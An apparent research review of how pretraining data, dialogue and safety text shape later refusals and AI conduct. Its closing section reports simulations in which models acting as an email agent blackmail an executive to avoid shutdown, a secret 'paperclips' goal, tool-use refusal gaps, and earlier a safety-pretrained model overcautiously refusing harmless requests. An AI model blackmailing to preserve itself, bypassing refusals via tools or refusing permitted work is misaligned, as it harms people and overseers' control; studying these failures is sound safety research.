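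They advise including specialised data as early as possible, which fits the company's business but goes further than their own results support. With only 30 million tokens of music, making music 1% of the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than mixing it in from the start. That schedule makes 6.7 passes over the music, and so does one of the shares they tried from the start, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, so repetition alone doesn't explain why starting late worked better.

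The larger-scale evidence concerns reasoning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 20% of which were questions with worked answers. One dataset was large and varied, with 336 billion tokens, and another had 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long solutions from strong models. The table gives average scores before and after fine-tuning on the small dataset. Scores after fine-tuning are lower because those tests were harder.

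| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Adding the small dataset to the large one made no difference after pretraining but raised scores by about four points after fine-tuning, so testing only the base model would not have revealed the benefit. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the model with no early reasoning data raised its average only to 34.0, which was still below all the others.

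Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for weak pretraining. But the other models had trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning that this model never received, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of earlier data from that of more data. The comparison of quality with variety is also confounded, because the model given the small dataset must have trained on it many times over. Without repetition, its 1.2 million examples would have to average about 167,000 tokens each, the length of a long novel, to fill 200 billion tokens.

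When the same two models are compared on the same mathematics, science and code tests, the model with both datasets led the one with neither by an average of about 22 points after fine-tuning and 19 after reinforcement learning. The lead therefore shrank between those stages, though they also describe it as widening at every stage of post-training. It is still notable that the lead lasted, because the KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, was probably too weak to have preserved it.

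### What later training erases

To separate the effect of when a model sees scarce data from the effect of how much it sees, researchers have to hold the amount fixed. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, and added a third stage after pretraining and post-training, in which they fine-tuned the model for another purpose. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text mixed with anywhere from none to all of a music dataset, then post-trained them on the music and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry.

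Post-training first ran until the music loss stopped improving. At that point, all the models predicted music about equally well, regardless of how much music was in their pretraining data. But after the chemistry training, the models with more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

In a second experiment, each model was trained on the music data exactly once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Moving music data into pretraining raised the loss right after post-training but helped the model retain more after it was trained on chemistry. A developer who cares about both would therefore divide the data between the two stages. In the version without a fixed budget, early exposure also helped when the scarce data was FLAN, a large collection of instructions with responses, and a similar pattern appeared in models with one billion parameters.

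Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. If a feature of strength β is useful only for the music data, and music makes up a share α of pretraining, the feature's strength in the mix is αβ. The network learns features in order of strength, so it learns this one if αβ passes a threshold, which can happen at a small α when β is large.

Without early exposure, the music feature stays at exactly zero, and post-training can't increase it in this network. Post-training has to change features that music shares with other text instead, and the chemistry training then overwrites those changes. The argument assumes that chemistry training never changes the music feature, so it shows how early exposure could protect a skill, but not that it does so in a real model.

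Forgetting also runs the other way, since fine-tuning can damage what a model learned from general text. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on this damage. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text, $J_F$ the fine-tuning loss and $J_F^\star$ its lowest possible value. Fine-tuning takes K steps from $\theta_0$ with a step size η, and L limits how quickly the slope of $J_P$ can change. Then

$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \;\le\; -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_F(\theta_k)\big\rangle \;+\; L\,\eta\,\big(J_F(\theta_0) - J_F^\star\big)$$

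The first term is negative, and so reduces forgetting, when the same changes to the model improve both losses. The second term measures how much the model still has to learn. It follows from two bounds. Apart from the first term, each step can raise $J_P$ by at most $L\eta^2/2$ times the squared gradient of $J_F$, and for small enough steps, those squared gradients add up to at most $2/\eta$ times the possible drop in $J_F$.

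Midtraining on related data shrinks the second term, because the model starts fine-tuning closer to its target. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee that the model forgets less, but the measurements for mathematics are consistent with less forgetting. In a one-billion-parameter model, a midtraining mix with 12% mathematics reduced the loss after fine-tuning from 0.942 to 0.851 on school mathematics problems and from 3.134 to 3.018 on web text. A mix with 20% code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888 but hardly changed the loss on web text.

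Developers who can't change pretraining can instead mix general text into fine-tuning. This "replay" usually protects old skills, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that it can also improve learning of the new skill. In experiments on small models, with 4 billion training tokens in total and 4 million tokens of target data, reaching the same loss without replay would have required 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data and 1.09 times as much code. (A caption in the paper lists 1.87 as the figure for mathematics.) With 8-billion-parameter models, replay raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

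In the specialized pretraining experiments, though, replay didn't make up for introducing the specialized data only at fine-tuning. With 10% general text in fine-tuning, models pretrained without music improved, but they still did worse than those pretrained with it.

### Saving scarce data for the end

Many developers hold their best data back until late in pretraining. The influential 2024 paper *Does your data spark joy?* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and gave small specialised datasets a larger share of the mix near the end. Scores rose by up to 6.9 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 8.3 on school mathematics and 6.2 on a programming test. Using this mix for the last 10% to 20% of training gave the best balance between these tests and general language ability. The method also meant that comparing datasets took less computing, because only the last part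 of the run had to change.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates any comparison of early with late data. *ReMiT* (2026) notes that midtraining usually combines its richer mix with a rapid fall in the learning rate to nearly zero. Kotha and Liang found that confining the fall to the last tenth of training, instead of spreading it over the whole run, made the mathematics data about 28 times as effective, a far larger gain than any they got from moving data.

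With that schedule in place, they searched for the best timing. Replay alone made the target data 1.53 times as effective for code, 1.85 times for mathematics and 2.06 times for instructions. Also allowing target data in the first stage raised the figure to 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instructions, but left it at 1.53 for code.

Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse, with clear gains for code and hardly any for instructions. The instruction results may conflict because the two studies used different tests. Kotha and Liang measured loss on held-out examples from FLAN, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on other datasets, including a small set of chat demonstrations. Early exposure may teach a model the patterns of one instruction collection without making it much better at chat in general.

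For code, Liu and colleagues varied both the start of midtraining and the share of code. An 80% share gave the best results when it began early, but when it began 105 billion tokens into a run of 128 billion, it did much worse than a 10% share begun at the same point. If each mix ran to the end, the early 80% model trained on about 93 billion tokens of code and the late one on 18 billion. That difference could explain why the early model did better, but not why the late 80% mix did worse than the late 10% mix, which contained an eighth as much code. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model becomes less able to adapt to a large change late in training.

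Other results conflict in the same way. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tested abstract, non-language data and found the largest gains on question answering when the data came before language pretraining, smaller gains when it came during pretraining, and no average gain when it came after. *PRISM* (2026) applied the same midtraining recipe at three points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, and the latest point worked best for mathematics, code and science. But the paper acknowledges that the latest checkpoint may also have been the strongest model before midtraining.

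I'd expect some of this conflict to disappear with clearer terms.

In the specialized pretraining experiments, "early" exposure to the scarce text continued throughout pretraining. To isolate the effect of early exposure, researchers would have to remove the scarce text partway through one model's pretraining and compare that model with one trained on the same amount later.

### From loss to conduct

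Nearly all of these results are losses or scores on tests of skill, which don't show whether a model will refuse a dangerous request or admit a mistake.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured conduct. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text: ordinary web pages, filtered web pages, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI conduct, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them. It contained only 219 million tokens, so the copy trained on it went through it 2.3 times.

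All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and came out within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Next came preference training for helpfulness, using DPO. It made every copy refuse fewer harmful requests, but the safety copy lost less than the web copy:

| Test of harmful requests | Refusals lost, web copy | Refusals lost, safety copy |
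|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. As in the music experiments by Feng and colleagues, a test given right after fine-tuning would not have shown the difference.

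Here, though, the safety text worked better when it came last. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Preference training then lowered refusal rates on the three tests by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first. In the second case, 500 million tokens of web text were enough to undo most of the benefit. However, Feng and colleagues cite other work in which safety data helped more the earlier it came.

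The safety copy was better protected, but it also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so the extra refusals did little to make the output safer.

The effect also shrank as the model's earlier training grew. The same 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusals after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Making up 1% of 4 trillion tokens would take 40 billion tokens of safety text. With 219 million tokens available, a developer would have to repeat them more than 180 times. That is far beyond any limit on useful repetition, so the developer would need a great deal of new text.

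## Dialogue and refusals in the pretraining corpus

Dialogue is an obvious choice for that new text, since people mostly use language models by talking to them. It includes human conversation from forums and transcripts, documents that a model has rewritten as conversations, and records of an AI assistant answering users. The most important difference between these kinds is who supplied the replies, because that determines which mismatches the text can reduce.

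| Kind of dialogue | Who supplies the replies | Mismatch it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversation | Forum posters, interview guests, support staff | Input shift, because the model sees more questions and more turn-taking |
| Documents rewritten as conversations | The original author, plus whatever the rewriting model adds | Input shift, and response shift where the document has a better answer than a forum would |
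| Records of an AI assistant | An assistant that a developer has already trained | Response shift, and missing support for things like refusals and tool calls |

Self-generated inputs remain a problem with all of these kinds of text, because the model is still reading what somebody else wrote. Replies in assistant records might depend slightly less on information that the reader can't see, because an assistant often has only the text of the conversation to go on.

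### Human conversation

Adding forum threads makes a forum-style continuation more likely, but it doesn't improve what the posters say. In the ibuprofen example, doubling the weight of forums would raise the share of "you'll be fine" answers from 75% to 86%, making the model more conversational but also more dangerous.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, measured how much conversation an open web corpus contains and what happens when a model sees more of it. GPT-4o labelled less than 2.7% of a sample of 10,000 documents as conversational. A count of audio transcripts, customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums gave 3.67%. They then trained models with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, varying only the share of those four formats:

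| Share of conversation | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 3.67% (natural share) | 43.2% |
| 10% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 44.1% |

The total gain is 0.9 points, and nearly all of it had appeared by 20%. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether the models became safer or better to talk to.

Google had already used a large share of dialogue in practice. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a chat model with up to 137 billion parameters and a corpus of 1.56 trillion words, half of it dialogue from public forums. (Google's later PaLM model also drew half its text from social media conversations, according to *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024).) Crowdworkers rated LaMDA's replies before and after fine-tuning:

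| Share of replies that were | Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | Pretrained, 137 billion | Fine-tuned, 2 billion | Fine-tuned, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific to the conversation | 46.5% | 49.8% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Safe | 84.8% | 88.0% | 93.8% | 95.2% |

Making the pretrained model almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only 3.2 points, and the smallest fine-tuned model was safer than the largest pretrained one. These results are expected under response shift because, as Thoppilan and colleagues note, the corpus contains both safe and unsafe examples, and pretraining teaches a model to predict both.

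In a role-playing test, the pretrained model received a single greeting in the voice of Mount Everest and then answered questions. It stayed in character in 85% of its replies, but only 18% of its replies were helpful. The fine-tuned model stayed in character in 91% of its replies, and 65% were helpful. When someone asked the pretrained model how tall it was, it gave no figure and added, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet."

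The fine-tuned system could also use a search tool and discard candidate replies that a safety classifier scored badly, so not all of the improvement comes from a change in what the model tends to write. The team also ran its classifiers over dialogue from the pretraining corpus and trained the model again on a clean sample. This resembles weighting by response, with rejected replies given a weight of zero.

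Thoppilan and colleagues left the effect of the corpus's composition to future work. Without a model of the same size trained on less dialogue, no one can tell whether the forums made LaMDA safer or less safe than ordinary web text would have.

### Documents rewritten as conversations

Rewriting can keep the content of a good source while changing its form. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *MIND*, had Llama 3 70B turn mathematical web pages into conversations, 500 tokens at a time, in seven styles. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 700 billion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion. About two thirds of those were mathematics, either as the original pages or in a rewritten form. The scores are for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

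| Form of the mathematical text | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 12.96 |
| Pages rephrased as prose | 11.68 |
| Two professors | 13.50 |
| Layman and expert | 17.74 |
| Interview | 20.92 |
| Two students | 21.30 |
| Teacher and student | 22.74 |
| Debate | 23.96 |
| Joint problem solving | 24.72 |

The dialogue format did little by itself. The two professors each assumed that the other knew the subject, so their conversations stayed close to the original text and barely raised the score. In the other styles, somebody had to explain a step or work it out, which gave the model reasoning that the web page had left out.

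Less repetition may account for some of the gain. The original pages in this comparison contained only 4 billion tokens, so the model went through them about eight times. Akter and colleagues also used the full collection of 14.7 billion tokens, which the model went through just over twice. With the full collection, the score was 20.47 for the original pages and 27.29 for conversations between two students. That style kept most of its advantage, which fell from 8.3 points to 6.8.

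The rewriting model can also add knowledge of its own. When Akter and colleagues replaced it with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the score for joint problem solving fell only from 24.72 to 22.37, which suggests that the added explanations matter more than the strength of the model writing them. *BeyondWeb* found only a modest benefit from the question-and-answer form. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.6% accuracy on benchmarks after training on ordinary web text, 58.4% after training on a mix that included pages rewritten as questions and answers, and 63.7% after training on a more varied set of rewritten texts.

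Developers now rewrite web text on a very large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text made by rephrasing web pages, some of them into question-and-answer pairs. If the rewriting model has been post-trained, as in MIND, some of its habits probably enter the new corpus.

### Instruction data and chat-only models

Instruction data pairs requests with the responses they should get, so it is closer to records of an assistant's conversations. In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) gave four models with one to two billion parameters an extra stage of pretraining and varied the share of instruction data in that stage from none to all. They then ran the same supervised fine-tuning on every model three times, with different random seeds.

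Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4o, rose with the share of instruction data both before and after fine-tuning. The largest gain came between 0% and 20%, and the scores levelled off between 80% and 100%.

Fine-tuning on a million examples didn't make up for a lack of earlier instruction data. Models that had seen only raw text in the extra stage scored 2.82 out of 10 on the English coding questions and 2.25 on the mathematics questions, while models whose instruction data was spread evenly over four subjects scored 4.65 and 4.29. But the instruction collection contained over 90 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning responses only about 0.4 billion. As in the experiments on front-loading reasoning data, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of earlier data from that of more data.

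This result may not conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that instructions in midtraining hardly helped, because their mix contained few instructions and they measured loss, whereas Kodama and Oda graded whole answers. Neither group tested harmful requests, so the better conversation scores don't measure safety.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, pretrained models only on chat, using 1.485 billion tokens of conversations that other developers had prepared for fine-tuning. The models have 8.8 to 29.5 million parameters, few enough to run on devices such as smartwatches. A micro model writes the first four to eight words of a reply, and a far larger model in the cloud continues it.

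The larger micro models wrote short replies about as well as several models with 70 to 256 million parameters. Fifteen study participants rated the joint reply as equal to one written entirely by the cloud model in 49% of cases, better in 28% and worse in 23%.

A tiny model can therefore learn from chat alone how to begin a reply. This doesn't show that a chat-only corpus would produce a good assistant, because the cloud model supplies most of the answer. The micro models also had supervised fine-tuning on another 323 million tokens of conversation. Cheng and colleagues compared them with models that differ in size and training method as well as data, so it is hard to isolate the effect of chat-only pretraining.

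### Refusals, rewritten documents and harm tags

Safety data changes the responses more directly. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and treated the harmful ones in several ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm and its context. A page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
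- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and says why. For variety, the team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations.
- The team also turned these dialogues into articles with the same moral lessons, which they called moral education.
- In text that remained harmful, they inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at 5% of positions.

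The tag makes possible a way of generating answers called SafeBeam, which extends several candidate answers at once and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each. SafeBeam drops the half in which the tag is most likely and keeps the most probable of the remaining answers. The model can thus learn from harmful text without having to imitate it when answering.

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning that included refusals then brought every model's rate close to zero.

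The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, which has nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

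Removing harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no experience of harmful material can't learn how to respond to it, which would be a case of missing support. They also say moral education brought the largest gain, but in the table it added 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusal dialogues and 10.2 for rewritten pages. Moral education might have added more if the team had introduced it before the refusals.

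The last step changes both what the model has learned and how the software chooses its answers. Even so, the tag worked much better when the team introduced it early in training. When they introduced it only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%.

These results matter most to developers who release their models' weights, because other people may fine-tune those models. A developer who keeps control of the finished model would have seen little difference on these tests.

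It is unclear how much pretraining on refusals increases unnecessary refusals. Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but later report no such loss on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that Maini and colleagues' model, SafeLM, tended to refuse harmless requests. It declined to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate", and it wouldn't design an advertisement for diapers.

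*Beyond Safe Data* also tested its own method, which adds regular safety reflections to pretraining. On a set of harmful prompts that Maini and colleagues had released for base models, the method lowered the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant lowered it to 1.01%. The starting rate was far below the 44% in the earlier study, so the two methods' final rates aren't comparable.

### When to introduce safety data

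*Safety Pretraining* included safety data from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data was introduced, the models were trained only on harmless text.

The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining depended on how the model generated answers. With ordinary sampling, starting 20% or 60% of the way through gave the safest base models, and the model that never saw safety data was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to associate the tag with harmful text.

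After mathematics fine-tuning, starting at around 20% was safest with ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make them comply. Starting at 20% or 60% helped against these attacks when the software used SafeBeam, but timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

An earlier start also means more safety data. A model that starts on the new mix 20% of the way through training uses it for the remaining 80%, while one that starts at 60% uses it for only 40%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter in its own right because more safety data didn't always make a model safer. That doesn't follow, because the same pattern would appear without any effect of timing if a moderate amount of safety data works better than either a little or a lot. A fixed-budget experiment like the one by Feng and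 colleagues would settle whether timing itself matters.

Adding safety data hardly reduced general ability. Average benchmark accuracy was 37.2% when the data was introduced earliest, 36.7% and 35.6% when it was introduced later, and 36.1% without it. With ordinary sampling, introducing the data early also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

### Base models that already refuse

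Some real base models refuse far more often than the 2% and 20% in the earlier methamphetamine example. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests in a chat layout. The base models refused 48% of them on average and their chat versions refused 90%, while both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%.

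Kissane and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks by computing a "refusal direction", which is a model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals, even when the direction came from the chat version. In those two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

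That mechanism could have come from several sources. The web now contains a lot of ChatGPT output, including refusals, and both models were trained after ChatGPT's release. In the discussion below the post, one commenter suspected that the models weren't pure base models. Another pointed out that the pretraining corpus for the next generation of Qwen models included instruction data and synthetic text from the earlier generation, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma's corpus. Nobody outside the companies could check what data the Qwen model that Kissane and colleagues tested was trained on.

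Results from older models suggest that chatbot output in the pretraining corpus doesn't fully explain refusals. LLaMA 1, whose web text predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it sometimes claimed not to understand. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Pythia 12B, trained on a public corpus, refused 13% of the requests, though it often produced nonsense. When the prompt described the speaker as a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, again partly by claiming it wasn't able to help.

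Text in the corpus that resembles a modern chatbot's refusal does not easily explain that jump. One commenter suggests that a base model would expect an "assistant" to have more scruples than a "henchman". If so, the prompt can bring out refusals that the model learned from text about people. But a count based on phrases such as "I'm sorry" may also include replies from a weak model that simply doesn't understand the request.

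Filtering alone seems a poor explanation for refusals. In experiments by Sam and colleagues, the base model trained only on harmless text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. They counted harmful completions rather than refusals, however, so the result isn't conclusive. Most plausibly, ordinary text teaches a weak tendency to refuse, and chatbot output and instruction data make it stronger and more fluent. How much each contributes is unknown.

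This also complicates comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions. If a company puts refusals into its pretraining data, its base model already reflects some safety training, so the comparison understates the effect of post-training.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the share of dialogue in pretraining and then measured safety after identical post-training. *BeyondWeb* varied the share but measured only benchmark scores. Kodama and Oda kept the later fine-tuning fixed but didn't test safety. Maini and colleagues tested safety after post-training, but they changed the content of the corpus along with its form.

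A suitable experiment would start from a corpus without chatbot output and replace, say, 20% of it with one of these texts:

| Replacement text | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| More ordinary web pages | The baseline |
| Human conversation | Whether turn-taking alone has an effect |
| Documents rewritten as conversations | Whether rewriting adds something to turn-taking |
| The same documents rewritten as articles | Whether that benefit depends on the dialogue format |
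| Assistant records without refusals | Whether an assistant's general conduct carries over to harmful requests |
| Assistant records with refusals | Whether the refusals themselves are needed |

Each version would need the same total number of tokens, the same amount of repetition and the same post-training. Researchers would count refusals of harmful and harmless requests, in single questions and in long conversations, and count them again after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Repeating the experiment with shares of 5% and 50% would show whether the effect levels off, and running it with several random seeds would show how much of the effect is noise.

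Maini and colleagues made their moral education articles from their refusal dialogues, so the two sets contain much the same lessons in different forms. They added one set on top of the other, but comparing two models, each trained on only one set, would largely separate the effect of form from that of content. If the articles protected a model as well as the dialogues did, developers would have little reason to make pretraining text look like chat.

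## Safety failures where post-training data did not reach

A model that has learned from thousands of chats to refuse harmful requests may still behave badly when it has an email account and a task to finish. The reversion hypothesis, suggested by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*, is that when safety training covers a kind of situation poorly, the model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, which is the base model's distribution over responses in that context.

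### What counts as reversion

The reversion hypothesis has a forerunner in "mismatched generalisation", a term Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used in 2023 for cases where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. They were mainly concerned with people who look for such inputs to get around a model's refusals. The reversion hypothesis also applies to situations nobody designed as an attack, and it adds a claim about where the model's behaviour in them comes from.

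The KL optimum suggests something similar, since it keeps the base model's odds wherever the reward doesn't favour one answer over another. But a real network shares its parameters between prompts, so post-training can also affect situations that its data never included. A model in such a situation might do any of these things:

- It might act as the base model would have, which is reversion.
- It might apply what it learned in post-training sensibly, as the developer hopes.
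- It might apply what it learned in a way that nobody intended.

If a model fails in a situation that its post-training data did not cover, that does not prove it reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining. It could also have generalised incorrectly from its post-training.

### Characters in the prior

Anthropic's persona selection model is one account of what the prior contains. In this account, a model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its pretraining text, and post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model may fill in the Assistant's missing traits from the AIs in that text.

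Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with an unfinished thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AIs in writing about AI takeover. Claude's post-training seems very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

On this account, each training example is evidence about which character is speaking. For two characters a and b, and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$, the odds become

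$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{data})}{P(b \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\,\prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, a)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, b)}$$

Suppose a base model gives odds of 4 to 1 that the assistant is conscientious rather than a schemer who behaves well until someone threatens it. Both characters would answer a question about cooking pasta in the same way, so a million such examples would leave the odds at 4 to 1. Ten examples that the conscientious assistant is twice as likely to produce would each double the odds, raising them to about 4,000 to 1. A very large amount of chat training could therefore fail to determine how the assistant behaves under threat.

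Training doesn't carry out this calculation exactly, and Anthropic considers it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions the base model on new evidence. The evidence from behaviour outside the chat format is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the chat template, it continued with the metadata of a programming notebook, as a base model might.

But post-training can also spread a model's preferences to text outside the Assistant's turns, which the model never had to write in post-training. In one experiment, a user says they will give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin lands heads and ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The model then continues the user's turn, starting at the coin's result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes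 about equal probability.

Anthropic is unsure how much an assistant's character explains its behaviour. Long reinforcement learning might create goals that don't belong to any character, or a mechanism that switches between characters to get a higher reward. The pretraining prior would have less influence on behaviour from either source.

### The blackmail tests

The best-studied case is a set of simulations that Anthropic published in 2025. A model plays Alex, an AI agent that manages email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it with another system, and that Kyle is having an affair. In the main version, Alex is also told to serve American interests, which the company's new leaders no longer put first. The emails suggest that honest persuasion has already failed and that nobody senior is available to overrule Kyle.

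The researchers ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models. These are some of the blackmail rates:

| Model | Replacement threat and conflicting goal | Replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was no threat or conflict. In the main version, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%.

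The scenario also provoked models from other companies, even though the researchers had adjusted it to provoke two Claude models. This may be because all these companies train on much the same web text, with the same stories about threatened AIs. But they also use similar post-training methods, which could explain the result too. The large difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which come from the same company, is also hard to explain by web text alone.

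Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. The story explanation might seem to predict the opposite, but this result doesn't refute it, because a character in a thriller also believes the threat is real. The model's own description of its situation therefore can't show whether the story explanation is correct.

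### The case for a gap in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models:

- The training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for particular abilities, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and the models had reverted to their pretraining prior.

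Anthropic now thinks this gap in its training largely caused the misbehaviour. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had worked for models that people mostly used for chat, but the training included little that resembled Alex's situation.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though its rate of misbehaviour as "Claude" was still quite high. This suggests that safety training had taught good conduct partly as a trait of a character called Claude. The result doesn't show where the misbehaviour came from, because a model that had learned it in some other part of post-training might also misbehave less under the name Claude.

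The researchers also tested the gap directly. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 some initial supervised training, then ran reinforcement learning on different sets of harmlessness exercises. Some sets added tool definitions to ordinary chats without changing the user's request. The tools were never useful for answering the request, but misconduct in the agent tests still fell faster with them than without them.

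This is suggestive evidence, because the new exercises resembled the blackmail scenario only in including a few unused tools. But the researchers also made the system prompts longer and more varied, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* describes a substantial reduction in misconduct, while the results section calls the improvement "small but significant".

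Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the other two explanations by noting that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without any of their new data. They ran that reinforcement learning only on exercises aimed at harmlessness, so the result is some evidence that this kind of training didn't encourage the misconduct, but it can't show whether training for coding or other abilities contributed to it in Claude 4.

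Other researchers have found a similar gap between chat and tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) presented each harmful request as a plain chat prompt and in two versions with tools. Models refused 44% to 76% of the chat prompts but often failed to refuse the same requests in the tool versions, a pattern found in all five model families tested. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports many more violations when tools are available, even with prompts that led to full refusals in text. *Mind the GAP* (2026) introduces a benchmark for runs in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

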